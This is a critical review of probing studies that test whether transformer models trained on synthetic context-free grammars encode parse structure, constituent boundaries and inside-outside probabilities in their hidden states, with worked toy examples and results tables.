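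The study doesn't report the posterior ceiling, so we can't tell exactly how much of the remaining error comes from the models rather than from ambiguity. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that in the cfg3 grammars the whole string determines the labels with high probability. DeBERTa's results give an approximate lower bound on the ceiling, since a probe could exceed the ceiling only slightly, through luck in its test strings. On cfg3h, the probe reaches 99.8 percent at levels 4 and 5 with DeBERTa's hidden states, so ambiguity can account for at most about 0.2 points of error. The standard GPT reaches 98.3 percent at those levels, 1.5 points lower. On cfg3f at level 5, the GPT models are about two points below what is possible, judging by DeBERTa's 99.6 percent.

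The GPT models may still contain some of the relevant information despite this deficit. Each of their hidden states reflects the string only up to one token, and the full-sequence probe can only add up information from those states. Working out a label from the whole string may require combining information from different positions in ways that addition can't. DeBERTa combines information from both sides inside the network, before the probe reads its hidden states.

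This method is less informative at levels 2 and 3 of cfg3f. The rotary model's 94.2 percent at level 2 shows that the ceiling is at least about that high, but it could be anywhere from there to 100 percent. The inside-outside algorithm could calculate the ceiling exactly for a sample of strings.

### Reading one position at a time

The full-sequence probe can show that the hidden states contain the labels, but not where. To locate them, Allen-Zhu and Li set most of the weights *wᵣ*(*i*, *k*) to zero. Their "diagonal" version keeps only the weights with *k* = *i*, so it labels each token from that token's own hidden state. The 16 matrices then merge into one, which makes this a single-position probe. The "tridiagonal" version also uses the hidden states immediately before and after.

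They evaluated these restricted probes for ancestor labels only at boundaries, where the left context includes the whole constituent. For level 4, for example, they used only tokens that end a level-4 constituent. A token that ends a constituent at level 2 also ends one at levels 3, 4, 5 and 6, so evaluating there tests whether the probes can recover all five labels from a single hidden state.

Allen-Zhu and Li report that the diagonal probe recovers the ancestors at boundaries almost exactly from the GPT models' hidden states. With an untrained network as the baseline, it doesn't recover the ancestors near the root from DeBERTa's hidden states at the same positions.

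The single-position result is stronger evidence about the model than the full-sequence one, because a probe that reads a whole string might assemble a label from fragments scattered over a hundred positions, none of which contains the whole label. A single-position probe works only if one vector at the end of the phrase encodes the label linearly. Training doesn't strictly require this, since the last-layer state only has to determine the next-token distribution, which three numbers can specify when there are three terminals and an end marker. A linear probe could hardly extract five separate three-way labels from those three numbers alone, so the hidden states at the ends of large constituents must hold much more than the next prediction uses.

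Allen-Zhu and Li point out that this result is conditional on the token being a boundary, and they identified the boundaries using the stored parse trees. A model could hold an ancestor label at every token, but the label might be reliable only at the ends of constituents. If nothing in the hidden states indicated where constituents ended, there would be no way to tell the reliable labels from the rest. It is therefore also necessary to show that the hidden states encode the boundaries.

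A left-to-right model often lacks the information to determine whether a constituent has ended. In the toy grammar, six of the eight derivations begin with ab. The first constituent is ab in four of them and abb in the other two. The hidden state at token 2 therefore can't distinguish the two cases, but the hidden state at token 3 can, because the third token is a in the first case and b in the second.

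| Does the first constituent end at token 2? | Derivations answered correctly | Posterior ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at token 2 only | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Hidden states at tokens 2 and 3 | 8 of 8 | 100% |

This is why the tridiagonal probe is useful. The state before adds no new tokens, but the state after gives one token of lookahead. In the cfg3 grammars one token isn't always enough, although Allen-Zhu and Li say the question is usually settled early. In the October 2023 version, they described the restricted probes' accuracy on boundaries as "decent". In the latest version, they say these probes predict boundaries accurately, and they conclude that the model stores boundary information close to the boundary.

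The full-sequence probe has exact accuracy figures for boundaries, and they look even better than those for ancestors. Their apparent improvement towards the root is misleading, because a string of 247 tokens, the median length for cfg3f, has around 100 boundaries at level 6 but only two or three at level 2. Almost every correct answer at level 2 is therefore a "no". The table converts the accuracies into the number of wrong answers in a string of this length. It estimates the number of boundaries by assuming that two-symbol and three-symbol rules are equally common.

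| Level in cfg3f | Boundaries per string | Standard GPT: accuracy | Wrong answers | Relative GPT: accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 99 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | about 40 | 98.3% | 4.2 | 98.8% | 3.0 |
| 4 | about 16 | 98.8% | 3.0 | 99.0% | 2.5 |
| 3 | about 6 | 99.3% | 1.7 | 99.5% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 99.7% | 0.7 | 99.8% | 0.5 |

For the standard GPT, the number of wrong answers is roughly a tenth of the number of boundaries at level 5 and more than a quarter at level 2. Wrong answers can include false alarms as well as misses, so these figures don't show what share of boundaries the probe misses. That share is needed to judge the ancestor result properly. If the probe finds 90 percent of the boundaries at some level, and the ancestor labels are right at 95 percent of all boundaries at that level, then both are right for between 85 and 90 percent of the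 constituents. This range can't be calculated from overall accuracy when the labels are so unbalanced.

Allen-Zhu and Li also checked whether the findings depend on all branches of the tree being equally deep. They made grammars that allow a symbol to be rewritten as a single symbol, which in effect lets some branches end earlier. They left two of these families, cfg8 and cfg0, out of the probing because many strings had more than one valid parse, so the labels of most tokens were not unique. For a third family, cfg9, they allowed only one nonterminal per level to have such a rule, and kept generating grammars until the sample strings had unique parses. The full-sequence probe and the probe at boundaries both gave similar results on cfg9. This result extends the findings to trees of uneven depth, but not to grammars with many globally ambiguous strings, where a probe would need to predict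 the probabilities of the alternatives.

In another variation, Allen-Zhu and Li hid the terminals of cfg3i by replacing each one with a random choice from a bag of words, much as "noun" stands for many different nouns. The text then contained up to 300 different words and none of the grammar's three terminals. The hidden terminals were visible without a probe, even before the first layer of attention, because the trained model's initial vectors for words from the same bag were strongly correlated.

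### From labels to a parser's table

Allen-Zhu and Li draw a larger conclusion from these results, which is that GPT models learn the grammars by something like dynamic programming. The argument begins with the table that a standard parser fills in. The entry DP(*i*, *j*, *X*) is true if nonterminal *X* can generate the tokens from position *i* + 1 to position *j*. It is a yes-or-no version of the inside probability. For the toy string abbaa, the table has five true entries:

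| Entry | Tokens | Part of the true parse? |
|---|---|---|
| DP(0, 2, A) | ab | no |
| DP(0, 2, B) | ab | no |
| DP(0, 3, A) | abb | yes |
| DP(3, 5, B) | aa | yes |
| DP(0, 5, S) | abbaa | yes |

The first two entries do not lead to a full parse. Both A and B can produce ab, but the grammar cannot complete what remains in either case. The other three lie on the true parse tree, and Allen-Zhu and Li call such entries the backbone. Verifying the backbone proves that the string belongs to the language.

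Boundaries and ancestors together determine the backbone. If tokens *i* and *j* are consecutive boundaries at some level, and the ancestor of token *j* at that level is *X*, then DP(*i*, *j*, *X*) must be true. In abbaa, the level-2 boundaries are at tokens 3 and 5, and the ancestor of token 5 is B, so DP(3, 5, B) is true. Since probes can recover both kinds of label from a GPT model's hidden states, Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the model holds enough information to support every entry in the backbone.

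Within the accuracies reported, this is sound as a claim about what information the model holds, but much weaker as a claim about how the model parses. Every correct parser ends up with the same backbone, including one that guesses a parse and backtracks when it fails. Dynamic programming is distinctive because it also stores partial results that the final parse may not use, so that it never has to compute them twice. For a 300-token string from a cfg3 grammar, rule lengths of two and three allow about 178,000 pairings of a span with a nonterminal that could in principle generate it, and the backbone contains only about 200 of them. The ancestor and boundary probes test for these 200. A sharper test would look for partial results that the final parse doesn't use, for example by checking whether the hidden state after ab records that both A and B are possible.

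Allen-Zhu and Li explain that a model generating a string from left to right needs a second table besides the parsing table. This table, DP₂(*j*, *X*), records whether symbol *X* may come next after the first *j* tokens. If there is a rule *Y* → *Z X*, if *Y* could begin after token *i*, and if *Z* generates tokens *i* + 1 to *j*, then *X* may follow token *j*. In the toy grammar, S can become B A and B can become aa, so an A may come after aa. To give the right probabilities, the model needs a version of this table that stores probabilities instead of yes or no. These are the entries that bear directly on the next token, and the ancestor and boundary labels don't include them.

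The other part of the argument comes from attention. To recognise a parent, a parser has to combine the results for its children. If one child covers tokens 21 to 30 and the next covers 31 to 40, something has to connect position 40 with position 30. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance and found that the ends of constituents attend unusually strongly to the nearest ends of other constituents. This fits their account, but it is a correlation. It shows where the model could be fetching information from, but doesn't show what it fetches or whether its predictions depend on it.

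Allen-Zhu and Li claim that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, without claiming to have identified a specific algorithm. They call the evidence "strong", which seems too strong a word, because many algorithms would produce the same labels and nobody altered the attention patterns to test their effect. The abstract of the journal version is more exact, stating that hidden states linearly encode the parse structure and that attention patterns align closely with the information flow of dynamic programming.

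### Why DeBERTa falls behind near the root

On cfg3f, probes read DeBERTa's hidden states more accurately than those of any of the three GPT models at levels 5 and 4, but less accurately than those of any of them at levels 3 and 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the training task explains this. A model may need only the nearest 20 or so tokens to fill in a missing one, so matching local patterns can be enough. A model that writes a string from the beginning has to plan further ahead, because each choice must fit into constituents that may be hundreds of tokens long.

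The size of the constituents makes this plausible. In cfg3f, a level-4 constituent averages about 16 tokens, which fits within a neighbourhood of 20, but a level-3 constituent averages about 39. Between those two levels, DeBERTa's accuracy falls from 96.3 to 84.0 percent on cfg3f and from 95.5 to 85.6 percent on cfg3g.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the results on cfg3h. Its constituents are nearly as long, and filling in a missing token should be at least as local a task, yet DeBERTa reaches 99.7 percent at level 3 and 100 percent at level 2. Perhaps in an easier grammar the lower labels largely determine the higher ones, so a linear probe can recover the higher labels from local information. Another possibility is that DeBERTa hadn't finished learning the two hardest grammars.

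Allen-Zhu and Li present their explanation as something to be expected, and they report no experiment that isolates it. Their comparison does rule out one alternative. They built the relative GPT with DeBERTa's own method of encoding distance, so that method can't be what holds DeBERTa back. But DeBERTa still differs from the relative GPT in at least three ways:

- Its attention reaches in both directions.
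- It predicts masked tokens instead of the next token.
- It makes predictions at only 15 percent of positions.

The last of these could matter a good deal. Over 4.9 billion tokens, a left-to-right model receives a training signal at nearly every token, while a masked-token model receives one at about 740 million. Allen-Zhu and Li chose unlimited fresh data partly so that they could report failures without worrying about the size of the training set. Fresh data removes the risk of too little variety, but a model could still be undertrained.

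The boundary test is also limited as evidence against DeBERTa because it checks only one place where the label could be stored. A left-to-right model can't fully determine a constituent's label before the last token, so the boundary is the natural place to look. DeBERTa receives the whole string at once and could store the label at the first token, in the middle or across the whole constituent, so a weak result at the last token may mean only that the label is elsewhere. The full-sequence probe avoids this problem, which makes its result of 77.5 percent at level 2 better evidence of a weakness.

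Because the grammar is known, one could test the 20-token explanation without training another network, by calculating how well an ideal predictor fills in a missing token from the 20 tokens around it and from the whole string. If the two results were almost the same on cfg3f, representing the largest constituents would do little to improve DeBERTa's masked-token predictions. If the whole string helped substantially, the cause would have to lie in how DeBERTa learns.

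## Probing for parse trees and parser probabilities

Ancestor and boundary labels suit a grammar with fixed levels. Zhao and colleagues used an English-like grammar without fixed levels, so they chose other targets for their probes. One probe recovers the shape of the whole parse tree, without the names of the nonterminals. The other predicts a probability computed by the inside-outside algorithm, which is roughly how likely a given stretch of text is to be a constituent.

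Their grammar is probabilistic and was learned from the Penn Treebank. They generated 10 million sentences from this grammar, averaging 25 words each, and used them to train six versions of RoBERTa with different numbers of layers and attention heads. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT that also predicts masked tokens.

### From depths to a tree

The tree probe follows a method that Vilares and colleagues had developed on BERT. For each pair of neighbouring words, one finds the smallest constituent that contains both and notes its depth in the tree. Two words in the same small phrase share a deep constituent, while two words on either side of a major break share only a shallow one. The target at word *i* is the change in depth from one gap to the next:

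*t*(*i*) = depth(*i*, *i*+1) − depth(*i*−1, *i*).

For the toy string abbaa, with abb as an A and aa as a B, the depths are as follows.

| Gap between tokens | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest shared constituent | abb | abb | abbaa | aa |
| Its level | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The targets at tokens 2, 3 and 4 are therefore 0, −1 and +1. Adding up these changes recovers the depths, except for an unknown starting value, which doesn't matter because only comparisons between gaps count. Splitting the string at its shallowest gap, and then splitting each piece the same way, rebuilds the tree. Here the first split gives abb and aa. The two gaps inside abb are equally deep, so that piece divides into three tokens at once. AIhub's *The limitations of limited context for constituency parsing* (2021) uses the same idea with the scale reversed, so that higher splits get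 larger numbers, and explains that one number per gap is enough to determine the tree.

Errors in this method carry over from one gap to the next. Suppose the probe predicts 0 instead of −1 at token 3. The depths are then 2, 2, 2 and 3, and the string splits into a, b, b and aa. The rebuilt tree is missing the constituent abb. Its two constituents, aa and the whole string, are correct, but the true tree has three, so precision is 1 and recall is 2/3. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 80 percent.

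Zhao and colleagues gave the probe a word's hidden state concatenated with the hidden state of an end-of-sentence marker. They tried a linear probe and a neural network with one hidden layer of 16 units. They trained each probe on 10,000 sentences and tested it on 2,000 new synthetic sentences or on a held-out section of the Treebank.

### How good the trees are

The table gives F1 scores, averaged over sentences, for the model with twelve layers and twelve heads. The last column shows scores for a probe trained on synthetic sentences and tested on real ones.

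| Method | Synthetic sentences | Treebank sentences | Synthetic to Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-outside algorithm with the full grammar | 81.6 | 78.8 | 78.8 |
| Small network, best layer | 73.7 | 71.3 | 67.0 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 71.3 | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| Small network, initial vectors of three adjacent words | 62.7 | 63.9 | 57.0 |
| Small network, initial vector of one word | 39.1 | 39.3 | 33.3 |

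The first row is the fairest standard, since even a parser that knows the grammar scores only 81.6 on sentences generated from it, because they are ambiguous. That score isn't a strict ceiling, because the algorithm chooses each constituent by its most probable single label, while F1 ignores labels. But it's close enough to show that the probes, which score 26 to 29 points below perfect, are only about eight to ten points below what the grammar allows.

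The share of the score that can be credited to the model's own parsing depends on the baseline. Zhao and colleagues mainly compare the best layer with the vectors that enter the first layer, which encode only a word and its position. The best layer scores about 35 points higher. On the Treebank, the rule of always branching to the right also scores below 40. But a probe that receives the initial vectors of a word and its two neighbours already scores 62.7 without any attention. Twelve layers of trained attention add 11 points to that baseline. Zhao and colleagues call this result surprising. They kept the one-word input for their main experiments because the three-word input already contains context, which makes it hard to find a baseline for it.

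The 11 points may understate the difference. A binary tree has many small constituents and few large ones (in a perfectly balanced tree, half of them are pairs of words), and F1 counts them all equally, so a probe can score well even if it misses most of the long ones. With BERT on natural English, Vilares and colleagues found that F1 was above 80 percent for two-word constituents but below 60 percent for ten-word ones. If the adjacent words mostly help with short constituents, the model's contribution to long ones could be larger than the average suggests. Zhao and colleagues don't break down their tree scores by length, but their second probe does separate lengths.

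The last column checks whether a probe might be parsing by meaning. Neither the model nor the probe was trained on real English, so neither could have learned which words go together in meaning. The score is four or five points lower than with a probe fitted on the Treebank. The drop could be due to meaning, or equally to differences between real sentences and the grammar's imitations.

### Why a probability is a sharper target

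A rebuilt tree either includes a stretch of text as a unit or doesn't, so it can't show any uncertainty about that stretch. In the toy grammar, the two parses of abab have the same shape, so a tree probe would score 100 percent on it without detecting the ambiguity. An ancestor probe, in contrast, can reach at most 50 percent accuracy on the opening ab, whatever the model represents, because the stored label is A half of the time and B the other half.

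One model might always represent the opening of abab as A, while another represents A and B as equally likely. Only the second matches the grammar. Yet a probe that reads the first model correctly has an accuracy of 50 percent, and so does a probe that reads the second and has to break the tie. If the target is instead the posterior probability of A, which is 1/2, the second model can match it exactly, while the first is off by 1/2.

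Graded targets also remove the minimum that ambiguity sets for the loss. Zero error is possible, so any error comes from the model, the probe or the fitting. (A probe trained on hard labels can also learn graded probabilities, because averaging over many examples of A and B pushes its output towards 1/2. The information is lost when the researcher keeps only the top choice.)

The target that Zhao and colleagues chose is a little different from the posterior of one label. For a stretch from *i* to *j*, they multiply the inside and outside probabilities for each nonterminal and keep the largest product,

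*s*(*i*, *j*) = max_X α(*X*, *i*, *j*) · β(*X*, *i*, *j*),

and then divide by the largest *s* in the sentence. The whole sentence is always a constituent with the start symbol as its label, so the largest *s* is simply the probability of the sentence. The target is therefore the posterior probability of the most likely label for that stretch. For the opening ab in four toy strings it works out like this:

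| String | Is ab a constituent? | Posterior of A | Posterior of B | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abaa | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ababb | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| abab | yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| abbaa | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In abab, ab is certainly a constituent but its label is uncertain, so the target is 1/2. The target would also be 1/2 for a stretch whose label was certain but which had only an even chance of being a constituent. The target also has the same value for abaa and ababb, even though the labels differ. A separate target for each nonterminal would distinguish these cases, but it would require predicting many more quantities (1,600 per stretch for this grammar).

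### Reading a pair of endpoints

A stretch of text has two ends, so the probe receives the last-layer hidden states of its first and last words. Zhao and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each length. The linear version predicts

*u* · *hᵢ* + *v* · *hⱼ* + *c*,

where *u* and *v* are lists of weights and *c* is a constant. It scores the two ends independently and adds the results, which is a real handicap here. Suppose that one vector records whether a phrase could start at *i*, that the other records whether a phrase could end at *j*, and that each is true half of the time. If the target is 1 only when both are true, the best a sum can do is predict −1/4 when neither is true, 1/4 when one is, and 3/4 when both are. Its correlation with the target is then about 0.82 even though the two vectors together determine the answer exactly.

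A bilinear probe, *hᵢ*ᵀ*Mhⱼ*, would solve this by multiplying each feature of one end by each feature of the other. Zhao and colleagues instead used the small network with 16 hidden units, which can also represent interactions between features. With hidden states of 768 numbers, the network has about 24,600 weights, compared with about 1,500 for the linear probe. They measured the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the targets on Treebank sentences.

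| Words in the stretch | Linear probe | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The stronger probe makes little difference for pairs of words but a large difference for ten-word stretches. On tree shapes it gains only about two points. The large difference could arise because the hidden states encode long constituents in a form that depends on both ends together, or because the probe does part of the parsing itself. Zhao and colleagues favour the first explanation because the two probes do about equally well on the initial vectors, so the stronger one helps only when the vectors contain context. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since richer vectors also give the probe more to compute with. Control tasks, which test how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels, are a more direct check.

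The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, is 86 percent for two-word stretches and 59 percent for ten-word ones with the small network, but only 26 percent for ten-word ones with the linear probe. A 25-word sentence contains 16 stretches of ten words, and at most two of them can be constituents in any one parse, so nearly all the targets are close to zero. A probe can then reach a high Pearson correlation by picking out the few probable constituents. Zhao and colleagues also compared rankings, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.71 for two-word stretches and 0.43 for ten-word ones. They attribute the drop to the many tiny probabilities, which are very hard to rank correctly. Their preference for the Pearson figure is defensible because the likely constituents matter most, but the low rank correlations mean that the probe doesn't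 recover the parser's full table of probabilities.

A probe fitted on synthetic sentences from the grammar predicted the probabilities of stretches of real sentences in the Treebank almost as well as those in new synthetic sentences. The tree probe carried over less well, perhaps because it was tested against linguists' annotations, while the probabilities were computed from the grammar itself. The exact algorithm's score of 78.8 shows how often the grammar and the annotations differ.

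### Why the correlation doesn't identify the algorithm

Zhao and colleagues suggest that masked-token training has an implicit bias towards the inside-outside algorithm. But in an appendix they concede that the model may be using a very different mechanism whose hidden states happen to contain the probabilities this algorithm computes.

The caution is right because the posterior probability of a constituent depends only on the sentence and the grammar, so any correct method gives the same number. For a short string, one could list every parse and add up the probabilities of those that contain the constituent, as the toy examples do. Parsers can also work in very different orders. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) describes transformers that handle many parts of the string in parallel and run the same layers repeatedly, so the number of steps grows no faster than a power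 of the logarithm of the string's length.

That is logarithmic time, exponentially faster than a naive version of the dynamic programming that Allen-Zhu and Li describe. Finding the right table entries with a probe doesn't show which of these procedures computed them.

The results for the six models, shown below, provide some evidence about the procedure. Perplexity, in the second column, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The tree scores are for synthetic sentences, and the correlations are for Treebank sentences. Both use the small network as the probe.

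| Layers and heads | Perplexity | Tree F1 | Correlation, 2 words | Correlation, 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 12 heads | 106.7 | 73.7 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 6 layers, 12 heads | 104.6 | 73.6 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 3 layers, 12 heads | 105.8 | 72.6 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 1 layer, 12 heads | 110.6 | 64.8 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 12 layers, 24 heads | 104.5 | 73.3 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 12 layers, 3 heads | 117.4 | 62.6 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

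The two models that predict words worst also have the worst probe scores, which fits the idea that parsing helps prediction. The one-layer model's tree score is barely above the 62.7 that three adjacent words give without any attention. But the three-layer model does almost as well as the twelve-layer one. In the transformer that Zhao and colleagues built by hand, the inside probabilities for ten-word stretches would be ready only after the ninth layer. A three-layer model can't follow that schedule, yet its correlation for ten-word stretches is 0.75. Even in the twelve-layer model, tree scores are nearly level from the third or fourth layer on.

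The attention patterns support the same conclusion. In the hand-built transformer, each layer's heads attend to words a fixed distance away, and that distance grows by one word per layer. The trained models' attention distances also tend to grow in later layers, from an average of under three words for some first-layer heads to over twelve for some later ones. But heads within the same layer of a trained model cover many different distances, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge their construction can't explain.

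It's also unclear how close these models come to the best possible predictions. The exact algorithm has a perplexity of 50.8 when it fills in one missing word at a time, about half that of the models. These figures aren't directly comparable, because masked-token training normally hides several words at once, which leaves fewer clues for each. Without knowing the best possible perplexity on the models' own task, we can't tell whether the correlations are imperfect because the models haven't fully learned the task or because they predict well but represent the grammar in another way.

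A more specific test would separate the two factors in the target. In abbaa, the opening ab and the later bb both have a target of 0. The nonterminal A can generate ab, but an A there doesn't fit the rest of the string, while no nonterminal can generate bb. A model that runs the inside-outside algorithm has to treat these two stretches differently at some point, but a model that estimates the posterior directly doesn't have to. Probing for inside probabilities alone would help distinguish these models, but Zhao and colleagues probed only for the product.

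### Left-to-right models and a fixed tree

The tree-rebuilding method doesn't transfer easily to GPT-style models, because their hidden states often precede the words that show where a constituent ends. Letting the probe look a few tokens ahead doesn't solve this in general. AIhub presents a theorem that depth measures using everything to the left and a fixed number of words to the right are severely limited in the trees they can represent, however large that number is. Measures with access to the full sentence can represent any parse.

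Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, study the left-to-right case by probing for the information that classical parsing algorithms use. They trained standard transformers on text from probabilistic context-free grammars until the models' predictions accurately matched the true next-token distribution. They found the parsing information in the hidden states, where it appears in a "local-to-global" order. Early layers accumulate patterns from nearby tokens, and later layers combine these into a compact summary from which the model predicts the next token. This last step goes beyond the ancestor and boundary labels of Allen-Zhu and Li, which don't cover what can come next.

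Zhou and colleagues also built by hand a transformer that parses grammars with two-symbol rules. Its depth grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. For comparison, a balanced binary tree over 64 tokens has six steps from root to token, while the inside-outside construction would need 127 layers for a string of that length. They report that their trained models closely match the hand-built transformer in both predictions and internal representations.

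The match in predictions adds little information, since any two models close to the true distribution are also close to each other. The match in representations is more informative because the training objective doesn't determine the quantities being compared. But we would expect the local-to-global order from almost any procedure that builds large phrases out of small ones, because a layer can only combine what earlier layers have computed.

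How far the finding extends depends on the grammars. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, notes that the experiments of Zhou and colleagues used only a fixed tree shape. When every string has the same tree, a token's position determines which constituents it belongs to, and the model doesn't have to find any boundaries. Parley and colleagues say of such grammars in general that parsing is not necessary. The inside recursion loses its sum over split points and becomes

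α(*X*, *i*, *j*) = Σ *P*(*X* → *Y Z*) · α(*Y*, *i*, *m*) · α(*Z*, *m*+1, *j*),

where *m* is the one split point that the tree allows. For a balanced binary tree over 64 tokens, there are 63 constituents of two or more tokens to keep track of. If the shape were unknown, any of 2,016 stretches might be a constituent.

A fixed tree shape also makes the prefix easier to summarize compactly. In a balanced binary tree over 16 tokens, the first 13 always divide into complete constituents of eight, four and one. The inside probabilities of those three constituents contain all the information in the prefix that helps predict the next token. With variable shapes, the same 13 tokens could divide in many ways, and the summary would have to cover all the plausible ones.

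Labels can be uncertain even when the tree's shape is fixed. If every phrase in the toy grammar had exactly two tokens, abab would still have two parses, because A and B can both become ab. A fixed-tree experiment can therefore test whether a model represents graded probabilities for labels, but not whether it weighs alternative sets of boundaries, which is the part of parsing that requires the full inside-outside algorithm.

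Parley's results directly suggest that the difference matters. He trained GPT-2-style transformers to predict the last token of strings from a random grammar with three levels of rules. With a fixed tree of three-way branches, a three-layer transformer reached the best possible loss. When the training strings mixed two-way and three-way branches, six layers were enough to reach it but three were not, even with wider hidden states, various training settings and about 10 million steps. He conjectures, without proof, that four layers is the minimum, and a failed search over settings doesn't prove that three are too few. Still, if a model needs extra layers once the tree shape varies, one that closely matches a hand-built parser on fixed trees may not do so on the grammars of Allen-Zhu and Li or on anything resembling English.

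## When and where the symbols appear: layers and training

Researchers can fit a probe at every layer of a model, or at checkpoints saved during training, to learn the order in which the grammar's symbols become decodable. A bottom-up parser has to identify the parts of a constituent before it can label the whole. If transformers work in a similar way, symbols near the tokens should become decodable in earlier layers than symbols near the root. They may also become decodable earlier in training, since a model is unlikely to learn to combine parts that it can't yet recognise.

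### Low levels first

Allen-Zhu and Li refitted their full-sequence probe throughout the 100,000 training steps, for both the standard GPT and the version with relative attention. They don't name the grammar for this experiment, but the final scores match only those for cfg3f, their hardest grammar. The table gives the percentage of correct ancestor labels at selected checkpoints. It omits level 6 because both models had reached at least 99.5 percent there by the first checkpoint shown.

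| Training steps | Standard: level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Relative: level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| 2,500 | 84.2 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 68.7 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| 10,000 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 97.1 | 93.2 | 87.5 | 83.4 |
| 25,000 | 97.2 | 90.6 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
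| 50,000 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 84.4 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Final model | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |

The second row needs to be compared with the first. After 2,500 steps, the probe scores 68.7 percent at level 2 on the standard model, almost the same as the 68.6 percent it scores on an untrained network. At level 4 it scores only 57.2 percent, but that is a gain of about 13 points over the untrained network. The higher score at level 2 is therefore not evidence that the model learned the top of the tree first. Boundary accuracy at level 2 shows no gain at all, since the probe labels 99.4 percent of tokens correctly both at this checkpoint and on the untrained network.

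The standard model makes half of its eventual gain over the untrained score within 5,000 steps at level 4, after a little over 20,000 at level 3, and after about 35,000 at level 2. The relative model follows the same order but is much faster, reaching the halfway point within 5,000 steps at level 3 and within 10,000 at level 2.

The lower levels also keep improving while the model learns the higher ones. Between 25,000 steps and the end of training, the standard model's score rises from 74.4 to 85.9 percent at level 2 and from 90.6 to 94.3 percent at level 4. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to "backward feature correction", in which training the deeper layers helps correct what the earlier layers have learned. They warn that the layers therefore can't be assumed to be trainable one at a time, even though the model learns the levels from the bottom up. Their explanation may be right, but the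 curves would look the same if the model were simply slow to finish learning level 4. Freezing the early layers once level 4 became decodable would distinguish the two explanations.

Allen-Zhu and Li also fitted the probe to each of the twelve layers of both fully trained models. Labels again become decodable from the bottom up, with those near the root decodable only in the deeper layers. The full-sequence probe can add up information from all positions, so a gain from one layer to the next reflects something that addition can't supply, such as finding the parent of a particular group of children. But this order, like the local-to-global pattern that Zhou and colleagues found, provides little evidence about which procedure the model uses.

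### Removing levels from the training data

Large constituents are harder to learn than small ones for many reasons, any of which could explain why they appear late. Removing the upper levels of structure from the training data while leaving the rest unchanged helps distinguish between them. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues designed a grammar that allows this in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024).

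Each symbol in their grammar expands into exactly two symbols, and this expansion happens four times, so every string has 16 tokens and the same tree shape. Every level uses the same four symbols, and the rules have random, unequal probabilities. Each of the 16 possible pairs of symbols has only one possible parent, so the whole string determines every hidden symbol, and the posterior ceiling is 100 percent.

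To "filter" the data at some level, the researchers draw each symbol at that level separately, given only the root, with the same probability it has at that position in the full grammar. The ordinary rules apply below that level. For example, filtering at level 3 leaves four blocks of four tokens. Each block still has its own normal tree, but neighbouring blocks are now linked only through the root.

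The models had four layers, each with one bidirectional attention head. Some learned to predict the root symbol and others to fill in a single masked token. Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared them with belief propagation, an exact algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the tree and is equivalent to the inside-outside algorithm when the tree's shape is known. They could also run the algorithm as if the data had been filtered at a given level, which gives the best predictions possible from short-range structure alone.

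At each stage of training on the unfiltered data, Garnier-Brun and colleagues measured how far the model's predicted probabilities were from those of each of these partial readers. The predictions were closest at first to the reader that treats the tokens as independent given the root, then to readers that account for larger and larger blocks, and finally to the exact algorithm for the full grammar. The mistakes of a model trained to name the root support this account. As it learned the long-range structure, it got worse on the most heavily filtered strings, which lack that structure. Its accuracy fell towards that of the exact algorithm when the algorithm wrongly assumes that the structure is there. A general improvement at the task would not explain this decline.

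This evidence on timing comes from the models' outputs. To study the hidden states, Garnier-Brun and colleagues probed each layer of a fully trained masked-token model. They trained each probe on 16,384 labelled strings to predict one of a token's ancestors from that token's hidden state. After the first layer, the probe could identify the parent that a token shares with its neighbour. After the second, it could also identify the ancestor over four tokens, and each later layer added another level, up to the root. Accuracy fell for ancestors above the level that matched the layer.

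These probes were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 64 units, so they could have done some of the parsing themselves. If the second layer only collected the four tokens of a block in one vector, a small network might learn which of the 256 combinations belong to which ancestor. Garnier-Brun and colleagues reply that the gap between layers rules out a result produced by the probe alone, because every probe had the same training strings. The gap shows that the layers mix in more and more of the string, but a layer that gathered more tokens without computing the symbol would produce a gap too. This alternative is less plausible for larger blocks, because eight tokens have 65,536 possible combinations, which is a lot for 64 units to learn to classify.

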